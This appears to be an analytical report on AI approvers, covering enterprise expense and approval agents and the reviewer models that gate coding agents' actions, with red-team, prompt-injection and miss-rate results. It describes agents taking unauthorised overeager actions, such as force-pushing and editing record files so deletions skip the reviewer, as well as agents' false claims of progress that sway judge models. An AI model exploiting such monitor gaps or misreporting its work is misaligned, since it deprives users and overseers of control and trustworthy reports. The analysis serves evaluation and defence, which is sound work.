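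The other doubtful input is the comments of earlier approvers. Some exceptions need approval at several levels, and the model takes the first approver's comments into account when it advises the second. Companies add levels partly to get a fresh opinion, but a second approver who relies on the recommendation may be getting the first approver's opinion in different words.

ServiceNow turns this skill on by default. It instructs approvers to select Approve or Reject "based on the tailored recommendations", which gives the recommendation more weight than the request itself. Approvers can refresh a recommendation to include new data. If the model's answer varies between runs, an approver could also keep refreshing until they get the answer they want.

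### Expense products that approve but don't reject

Intelligent Approvals can reject a request on its own. Three products for expenses and similar claims are more cautious, in that their documentation describes automatic approval but leaves rejection to people:

- Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, has a Policy Agent that checks card purchases and reimbursements against a written policy.
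- Airwallex, a payments company, lets customers add an "expense policy agent" to an approval workflow as if it were a colleague.
- Microsoft's Approvals Agent reviews working hours, expenses and materials in Dynamics 365 Project Operations, its software for managing projects.

This design protects employees from wrong rejections, since a person looks at every expense that the model would refuse, but it does nothing about wrong approvals. Airwallex's *Admin guide* says that the agent approves expenses it verifies "without waiting for a human review". The agent is therefore the sole decision-maker for those expenses, unless an approver or admin later overrules it. The guide nevertheless claims that the agent "can never be the sole decision-maker", because every rule must name a human approver for exceptions.

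The four products compare as follows.

| Product | Who decides | What sends a request to a person | What the software records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow Intelligent Approvals | The model approves or rejects clear cases, and people decide the rest | The model can't decide | An approval record with an explanatory comment, or notes that the AI reached no decision |
| Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* | The model can approve, and reviewers decide the rest | Uncertainty, missing context, an apparent violation, or a policy rule that requires a person | The recommendation, reasons, cited policy text, policy version and any override |
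| Airwallex expense policy agent | The model can approve, and the named approvers decide the rest | A flagged expense, an unsupported type of spending, a timeout, or an earlier human rejection of an expense the agent had approved | Every approval and escalation, with reasons |
| Microsoft's *Approvals Agent overview (preview)* | The model approves or only sorts, depending on the mode, and the project manager decides the rest | The entry doesn't meet the policy's criteria | A separate record of each classification |

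The way Airwallex handles timeouts is worth copying. If the agent doesn't respond in time, the expense goes to a person. If a company switches the agent off but forgets to remove it from a workflow, an admin has to approve at that step instead.

Airwallex also doesn't let its agent approve an expense again once a person has overruled the agent's approval and rejected it, however often the employee resubmits it. This prevents an employee from trying again until the model gives a different answer. The rule as Airwallex describes it doesn't cover an expense that the agent flagged and a person then rejected, so an employee could perhaps reword the explanation and get the expense past the agent on the second try.

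The products also differ in what they do without a policy. Airwallex's agent can still approve expenses, but it checks only for duplicate receipts, missing fields and obviously invalid values. A complete receipt for a private holiday could pass those checks. Microsoft's agent doesn't classify a type of entry until someone has uploaded a policy for it, which is the better default.

### Switching automatic approval on

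In Microsoft's product, an administrator enables the agent and chooses between two modes. In "Classify" mode, the agent marks each entry as "Ready for approval" or "Needs review", and the project manager still has to approve the ready ones. In "Classify and auto approve" mode, the software processes those entries without the manager. Microsoft recommends rigorous testing before using the second mode. The first mode suits this testing because the company can compare the agent's classifications with the manager's decisions on real entries. Microsoft's *Optimize processes with agent-led time, expense, and approvals* (2025) lists 30 September 2025 as the planned date for general availability, but Microsoft's guide to writing the policies describes the feature as a "production-ready preview".

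Ramp is less cautious with new customers. Ramp's *Set Up Policy Agent* notes that automatic approval may already be on for new businesses that use the default workflows, while companies with their own workflows have to turn it on. A new customer could therefore have an AI approver that nobody at the company chose. The company can limit it, for example to expenses below $1,000 or to particular departments and merchants.

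Testing is awkward too, because Ramp's agent runs only on live expenses. Ramp advises administrators to hide the agent's recommendations from ordinary reviewers during a trial, but notes that this doesn't stop the agent from approving expenses. The administrator also has to change the workflow so that a person still sees each expense.

### When the model and the employees have different policies

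ServiceNow's approach relies on one document, while Ramp's uses two. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* explains that the software converts a company's policy into a version for the agent, which leaves out text that isn't a rule and can add rules from the company's travel settings. The employees' version stays the same even if the agent's version later changes, and Ramp doesn't notify employees of those changes.

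The agent's version of the policy can also contain private notes. In Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews*, an accounting executive at the software company Glia says the company reimburses phone costs only for certain teams and didn't want to put this in the policy that all employees read. This is understandable, and human managers have often known about exceptions that weren't in the handbook.

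The arrangement can still be unfair to employees. When they text Ramp questions such as "What's my dinner budget when I travel?", it answers from the employees' version. If the finance department has lowered the limit from $80 to $60 only in the agent's version, an employee who asks first and then spends $75 will have broken the rule despite following the advice. She can't see the agent's assessment, so she may have trouble finding out what went wrong. A reviewer who knows only the employees' version may also be puzzled.

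According to Ramp's *Update your policy on the fly during expense review*, an admin who approves an expense that the agent marked as out of policy can choose "Policy is wrong" as the reason and edit the agent's policy during the review. This lets admins fix gaps while they still remember them. But the admin is changing the policy for everyone while looking at one sympathetic case, perhaps a colleague whose train was cancelled.

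Ramp's log helps with this because it records which version of the policy each assessment used. Someone investigating a strange approval six months later can find out which rules applied when it was approved. ServiceNow's description of its approval comments doesn't mention a policy version, so a company that uses Intelligent Approvals should keep every document it uploads and record the date each one took effect.

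### The vendors' performance figures

Both expense companies advertise impressive results, based only on their own figures. Ramp reports that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85 percent with "99%+ accuracy", that reviewers now need to check only 10 to 15 percent of transactions, and that customers catch seven times as much out-of-policy spending. Airwallex reports that its agent agrees with human reviewers 99.4 percent of the time. Neither company explains in these pages how it measured accuracy or agreement, or which expenses it included.

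The reduction in work is plausible, since most expenses are presumably routine. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret for the same reason. Suppose a company has 10,000 expenses and should refuse 100 of them. Software that approved everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99 percent of the time. An agent with 99.4 percent agreement would make 60 errors, and if all of them were wrong approvals, it would let through 60 of the 100 bad expenses. An agent with the same score could instead catch all 100 and wrongly flag 60 good ones, which would only take reviewers a little time to check.

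A customer can't settle this from Ramp's dashboard alone. The dashboard shows how often reviewers agree with the agent, but expenses the agent approves automatically may not have a reviewer.

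## How often do AI reviewers catch an agent's harmful actions?

The best published measurements of AI approvers come from coding agents, where a reviewer model judges an agent's actions one at a time. Neither Microsoft nor ServiceNow appears to have published an error rate for its AI approver. Microsoft advertises a lower chance of human error but gives no figure, and ServiceNow's pre-launch confidence score isn't an error rate on real requests.

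A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. It edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can, for example, list the files in a folder or delete them all. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's, Claude Code, normally asked users to approve risky actions one by one until early 2026, when each company added a mode in which a reviewer model decides instead. Researchers can test a reviewer by giving it actions they know to be harmful and measuring its miss rate, which is the share it approves.

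### How an action reaches the reviewer

Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on what it can do. By default it can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent must request approval to cross these limits, for example to download something or change a file elsewhere on the computer. In Auto-review mode, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

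This reviewer receives the request and a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the agent's actions and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent gets the reasons and is told to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user. It must not use a workaround to get the same result. Codex also interrupts the agent if, while it works on one instruction, the reviewer refuses three times in a row or ten times in the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too. It can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

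Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by type. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, there are three groups:

- Reading and searching go ahead without review, as does anything the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can usually undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions.
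- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewer works in two passes. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second pass runs only if the first flags an action, and the model then reasons about the action and makes the final decision. As in Codex, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try something safer. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops instead.

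Anthropic's reviewer receives less information than OpenAI's. It gets the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into an approval and keeps out hostile instructions planted in a file or web page. However, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the reviewer became worse at judging overeager actions. The miss rate was lowest when the reviewer saw only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

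### OpenAI's figures

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, users would have received all 720 requests.

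The snapshot shows how much work the reviewer saves, but not how many of the 713 approvals were wrong. In a sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of the requests that users had approved. If it denies the other 0.9 percent, it would deny six or seven of 720 such requests, about as many as in the snapshot. So users might have approved nearly all of the seven requests it denied. That wouldn't prove the denials wrong, because users approve almost everything, but counting them as seven prevented accidents would be a mistake.

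Dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's ordinary traffic to measure safety, so the researchers also tested the reviewer on artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of the overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by sending data somewhere or weakening a security setting. It denied 99.3 percent of selected prompt-injection cases, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

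The 99.3 percent figure covers only attacks that run the attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2 percent when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, which the reviewer caught less often. The researchers say that when the reviewer let these extra cases through, it was mostly because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. This may well be right, but it means that some of the test cases had debatable answers.

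Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. Their own human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The researchers also warn against relying on it to stop a model that is strategically hiding its intentions, because such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where it doesn't need approval.

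### Anthropic's 52 real cases

Anthropic's tests from March 2026 include a set of overeager actions that its agents had actually attempted, which is a rarer kind of test data. The table shows the errors after the quick pass alone and after both passes.

| Test cases | Type of error | Quick pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
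| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes almost all of the wrong rejections, but it more than doubles the miss rate. Anthropic accepted this because frequent blocks would make long sessions unusable. A company with different priorities could stop after the quick pass and send the flagged actions to a person. That person would see roughly one in twelve harmless actions and most of the harmful ones.

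The 17 percent miss rate deserves attention because it comes from real cases, but it represents about nine misses out of 52. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had approved the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code, and the reviewer treats the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version outweighed the benefits. It concluded that auto mode is much safer than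 no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### How well people do on the same commands

Few users seem to review permission prompts carefully. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93 percent of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent in August. A high approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of request.

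Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they get. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

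To compare people directly with auto mode, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

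The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, and that the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
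| Auto mode approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Of the 1,053 commands, the model and the tester both blocked 137, only the model blocked 800, only the tester blocked 6, and neither blocked 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent), compared with 937 (89.0 percent) for the model alone and 143 (13.6 percent) for the tester alone.

The person adds even less than a catch rate of 13.6 percent suggests. If the testers' errors were independent of the model's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode approved, but they caught 6. The commands the model missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, and two models can also miss the same commands.

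Fatigue is part of the reason people did so badly. The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Many of them probably weren't reading the prompts at all, and they had less reason to read them than a programmer whose own files are at risk.

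That is one of several reasons not to treat 13.6 percent as a general measure of human review. The testers were paid to work in an artificial environment, and the study comes from Anthropic, which sells auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used, or how often the testers and auto mode would each have blocked a harmless command in the same sessions. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study also doesn't show how either would do on subtle ones. Still, the gap between them is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through.

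### Real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took flagged sessions from May and June 2026 by customers who had agreed to this use of their data. The sessions had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and a model graded each one for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Auto mode had a lower rate of harm at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

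This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for everyday work but checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more of the dangerous work, and therefore more serious harm, even if people review it as well as the model does. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often serious harm happens across all sessions.

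At Gusto, auto mode refused at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, and the engineer found its refusals sensible. But Gusto didn't publish how many refusals were correct. Even a reviewer that wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions would block at least one in about 10 percent of sessions if each session contained 26 such actions and the errors were independent.

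### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it hadn't shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

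Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to make its changes, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement was general. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the miss rate on ordinary work may differ.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates but lists questions that the pilot left open. One is when a reviewer should step in. A reviewer that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop many harmless experiments, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to prevent the damage. Another question is how much information the reviewer should get, since more context helps it judge an action but also gives an attacker more room to mislead it.

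Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each in a web browser that an agent controlled. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. But without any reviewer, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent. The reviewer had almost nothing to catch, so the result is much stronger evidence that the models themselves resist such attacks than that auto mode catches them. Repeating 72 scenarios ten times also provides weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would.

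The same test is more informative about Codex. The attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and 5.83 percent of the time in Auto-review mode. That is a reduction of roughly two thirds, but the sandbox may account for part of it, because full access also removes the sandbox. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these numbers, so they may be out of date. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

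Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Later in August 2026, Willison (2026) reported that a researcher had disclosed a successful attack on auto mode.

### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 prompts for four routine tasks involved in running software systems: cancelling computing jobs, cleaning up stored files, deleting old branches of code and restarting services. The user's general aim was always clear, but the prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things the action could affect and how risky the environment was. In one scenario, the user was entitled to cancel only one job, but the system also contained a job with almost the same name and a shared one that the agent had to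 leave alone.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something. By the researchers' standard, 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0 percent. The reviewer model never received 51 of those 115 actions. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often directly edited the file where the system stored its records. Auto mode treats edits inside the project folder as harmless, so a deletion that would have needed approval as a command went ahead as a change to a text file.

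Even a perfect reviewer would therefore have missed 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 36 percent. The actual reviewer also missed 64 of the 91 it received, or 70.3 percent, and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate actions it reviewed. A stricter reviewer would miss fewer unauthorised actions but block more legitimate ones. When the stakes in a scenario were higher, the reviewer blocked far more legitimate actions but still missed about three quarters of the unauthorised ones.

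The reviewer rarely flagged the deletion of one precisely named branch that belonged to someone else, but was more likely to flag a command that deleted several branches at once. Ji and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to the size of the action instead of checking whether the user had authorised that target. Similarly, Anthropic found that in its own 52 cases the reviewer usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action.

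The 81 percent and Anthropic's 17 percent come from tests with very different cases, so they don't contradict each other. Ji and colleagues chose hard cases and built an artificial environment in which editing a file could take the place of a command. They used one agent model, ran each prompt once and relied mostly on another model to judge the actions, though its judgments agreed well with a human check of 50 of them. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. The 81 percent is best read as a warning about vague instructions, not as an estimate of the share of harmful actions auto mode would miss in ordinary work.

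### Harm that isn't visible in the command

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent independent test, describes a different kind of miss. In its example, a user asks an agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". A file in the project, the Makefile, determines what gets deleted. The command deletes only temporary files in one project, but the source code and its history in another. A reviewer that receives only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

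Wu and colleagues ran several approval systems on 682 tasks from an existing test called SABER, in which carelessly carrying out a reasonable request causes harm. With auto mode, 14.8 percent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent without an approver. They then built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Of these, 62.7 percent ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6 percent without an approver.

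These results reflect auto mode's design more than the product customers use, because the researchers replaced Anthropic's reviewer model with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and used an agent from another company. The runs without an approver also used different agent software, so the gap between 14.8 and 19.7 percent is approximate.

The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, then gives a model a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed and where it tried to connect. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

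When the researchers replaced Claude Code's reviewer with Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewer model, harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 percent on SABER and from 62.7 to 6.9 percent on the hidden-harm tasks. The improvement on SABER is useful, though smaller than the one on the hidden-harm tasks, which the researchers built themselves to measure the problem that Caper solves.

An additional experiment shows why a stricter reviewer isn't enough. Each of the 102 harmful tasks was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Without the report of effects, the researchers' reviewer allowed harm in 17.6 percent of the harmful tasks and blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless ones. With the report, it allowed harm in 7.8 percent and blocked only 1.0 percent of the harmless tasks. When the same model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files the command refers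 to, it allowed harm in only 3.9 percent, but it blocked no fewer harmless tasks than it had without the report.

Wu and colleagues didn't test Codex. In its default sandbox, Codex doesn't ask for approval to act inside the project folder, where most of the harm in their tasks would happen. OpenAI's denial rates of 90 percent and more therefore apply only to actions that reach the reviewer. Anthropic's 17 percent figure likewise doesn't cover harmful edits inside the project.

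### From shell commands to invoices and access requests

These percentages cannot replace the missing error rates for Copilot Studio and ServiceNow, but some of the causes of the errors also apply to those products. One cause is that some actions never reached the reviewer. In ServiceNow, trigger conditions that are too narrow keep a request from reaching the AI approver. In Copilot Studio, an inconclusive claim may be approved even though the model never accepted it. A company that measures only the model's decisions would miss both problems.

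Hidden effects are at least as much of a problem with invoices as with shell commands, because a dangerous command often looks dangerous, while an invoice for work that nobody did can look exactly like a genuine one. To tell them apart, the approver needs evidence from outside the document, such as a delivery record or the supplier's usual bank details. A human approver who lacks this evidence can phone the supplier, but Microsoft acknowledges that the model in an AI approval can't ask questions.

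Access requests are more like shell commands, since a role's name may not reveal what it permits. In a case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full control over the whole account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. It might have missed it if the role had been called "Finance Standard 2". Something like Caper's approach could work here, because software can list everything a role would permit before anyone grants it. Software couldn't test a real payment by making it and then reversing it.

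Judging whether an action was authorized may be easier in a company's approval workflow than in a coding session. A purchase order for ten laptops shows what was authorized more clearly than "clean up the PR" does, and an approver can compare it with an invoice for twelve. This should reduce the kind of error that both Anthropic and Ji and colleagues encountered, but only if the model has the purchase order.

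Anthropic protects its reviewer from prompt injection by withholding the files and web pages that the agent has read. An AI approver for invoices is harder to protect because it has to read the invoice, which an attacker may have written. Microsoft checks for prompt injection in AI approvals but doesn't state in its FAQ how many attacks the checks catch.

Human approvers in a company may also perform differently from the paid testers. A manager who approves ten claims a week from her own budget and knows the people who submit them has more reason to read carefully than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session. A clerk who has to clear 300 invoices before the end of the month may not do much better than the testers. There seems to be no comparable experiment on either kind of approver.

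The automatic return to a person would also need a new design. Both coding products count refusals within a session, because an agent that is refused repeatedly is probably doing something wrong. An expense workflow normally treats each claim as a new request, so it would first have to link repeated attempts at the same claim. Airwallex does this once a person has overruled its agent's approval.

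## What can go wrong when one model approves another model's request?

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent matches supplier invoices with orders and asks for permission to pay them, and a second model approves or rejects each request. This resembles the old practice of having two people sign a large cheque. The second signature was useful because the second person might notice what the first had missed and could check the facts independently, but a second model can't necessarily do either.

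### Shared errors

Suppose a supplier's prices include delivery under an annex to its contract, but the supplier adds a delivery charge to its invoice. The purchasing agent overlooks the annex and asks to pay the full amount. If the approver tends to overlook the same details, it will approve the request.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each model misses a share p of such problems, and their errors have a correlation of r. At r = 0, one model's misses tell you nothing about the other's, and at r = 1 both models miss exactly the same problems. The share that both miss is

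p² + r·p(1 − p).

If the requesting model and the approving model each miss a problem with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, both miss it with probability p² + rp(1 − p). The first term is the probability if the errors are independent, and the second is the covariance of the errors. If each model misses 10 percent of problems, both miss 1 percent when r = 0 and 5.5 percent when r = 0.5.

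These numbers understate the effect on the approver, because the agent asks to pay only the invoices it considers correct. The approver sees only the problems the agent missed. Dividing the formula by p gives the approver's miss rate on those problems, which is 10 percent at r = 0 and 55 percent at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, an approver that catches 90 percent of problems in a general test would catch only 45 percent of the problems it sees in use.

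Nobody seems to have measured r for invoices, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the one with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

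Different models can also wrongly reject the same request. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm picked one of these models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been independent. Similarly, an employee who resubmits a wrongly rejected claim to a different model may be rejected again.

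Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how similarity between models affects the way one judges another. Nine models marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers separately measured how much each pair's multiple-choice answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. This adjustment is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time still agree on at least 81 percent of the questions.

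All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent against 41. The researchers also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

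Both papers rely largely on exam questions and older models. An approval has only one wrong answer, so the formula also needs a slightly different measurement, namely whether two models are wrong about the same requests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) come closer to this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where they asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with reference answers.

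On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives nearly the same ratio. With an error rate (p) of 8 percent and a correlation (r) of 0.56, two judges both err on 4.8 percent of the pairs, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent.

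Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. If 3 percent of the references are wrong, three good judges will all appear to fail on those pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing some references barely affected the correlation, but they report this check for ten weaker judges, which were wrong far more often. The true correlation for the three strong models could be noticeably lower than 0.56.

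### Does another vendor's model help?

Using one vendor's model for the agent and another's for the approver may do little to prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different vendors had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between general language models and a separate class of "decision models". In its tests, the language models repeated nearly all the errors that one of these decision models had made with confidence.

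Adding a model that makes different mistakes helps only if that model is also accurate enough. The errors of much smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A majority vote of six leading and five small models was 91.5 percent accurate on the 400 pairs, below the 93.3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The mixed group did best on a second set of 300 pairs, which was much harder for the leading models.

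*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Opus in a fresh session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

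Song's study is also weak evidence. An automatic procedure matched the reviewers' findings with the planted errors, nobody can check the records of the same-model reviews against raw output, and the headline figure comes from one of the more favourable pairs of runs.

Using an approver from a different vendor can also add wrong rejections. In Song's test, about 9 percent of the false alarms from other vendors' models seemed to come from gaps in the models' knowledge, usually because the reviewer treated a real tool or feature as nonexistent. An approver could similarly reject an order for a laptop released after the approver was trained.

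Another vendor's model is a reasonable approver if it is at least as accurate as the alternatives, but a company can't assume that the rate at which both models miss a problem is the product of their separate miss rates. It can measure the overlap by running the agent and the approver on a few hundred old invoices with known problems and counting how many both miss. Adding a fixed rule may help more than adding a third model. Code that compares the invoice total with the order total can also fail, but it won't overlook an annex the way a language model does.

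### When the requester writes the evidence

The purchasing agent might include a note with each request, such as "All goods received, price as agreed." If the approver has only this note and the invoice, it can check whether they match but not whether the goods arrived. Even an honest agent may confuse two orders and confidently describe the wrong one.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much an agent's own account can influence a judge. It took 800 records of agents working on websites and rewrote only the agents' stated reasoning, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine models then judged whether each agent had completed its task.

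In one case, an agent had to book a stay from 30 March but selected 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected the mistake. After the researchers changed the agent's reasoning to claim that it had selected the correct date, the same judge accepted the booking, although it still had evidence of the wrong date.

When an agent falsely claimed progress, GPT-4o and another model judging its work accepted failed tasks 20 to 30 percentage points more often. More confident wording without new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Telling the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The increase fell from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini, a smaller relative of the o3 model that Microsoft offers for approvals.

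*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), an earlier test with maths problems, found a smaller effect. All 14 judges often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions that contained persuasive language. GPT-4o was the most robust, with scores at most 4.2 percent higher. The two papers measure different things, but together they suggest that false claims are more dangerous than a persuasive tone. A judge can check a maths solution by working through it, but an approver can't tell from a note whether a delivery arrived.

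Newer models may be harder to mislead. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were less easily persuaded. But they point out that a good decision-maker has to be open to persuasion. An approver that ignored every justification would reject an expensive flight even if the employee explained that the cheaper one had been cancelled.

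Suttle and Lillis study legal decisions, where a judge hears both sides. In a typical approval, only the requester makes a case. A company could have another model argue against each large request, but their experiment can't show whether this would make approvals more accurate, because it uses 15 court cases on which the judges disagreed, so there is no agreed right answer to compare with.

A more direct remedy is to stop relying on the requester for facts. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an evaluator should grade signals recorded in external systems, and not the agent's own description of its work. For the invoice, the workflow could obtain most of the facts itself:

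| What the agent claims | Where the workflow can check |
|---|---|
| The goods arrived | The warehouse's delivery record |
| The price is as agreed | The order in the purchasing system |
| These are the supplier's bank details | The company's supplier register |
| The department head agreed | The stored approval |
| The payment is urgent because production will stop | Probably nowhere |

These records are safer because someone else created them, usually before the request and for a different purpose. The company would now approve a payment wrongly only if the request was mistaken and the warehouse had made a matching mistake. In Copilot Studio, the maker has to build these lookups.

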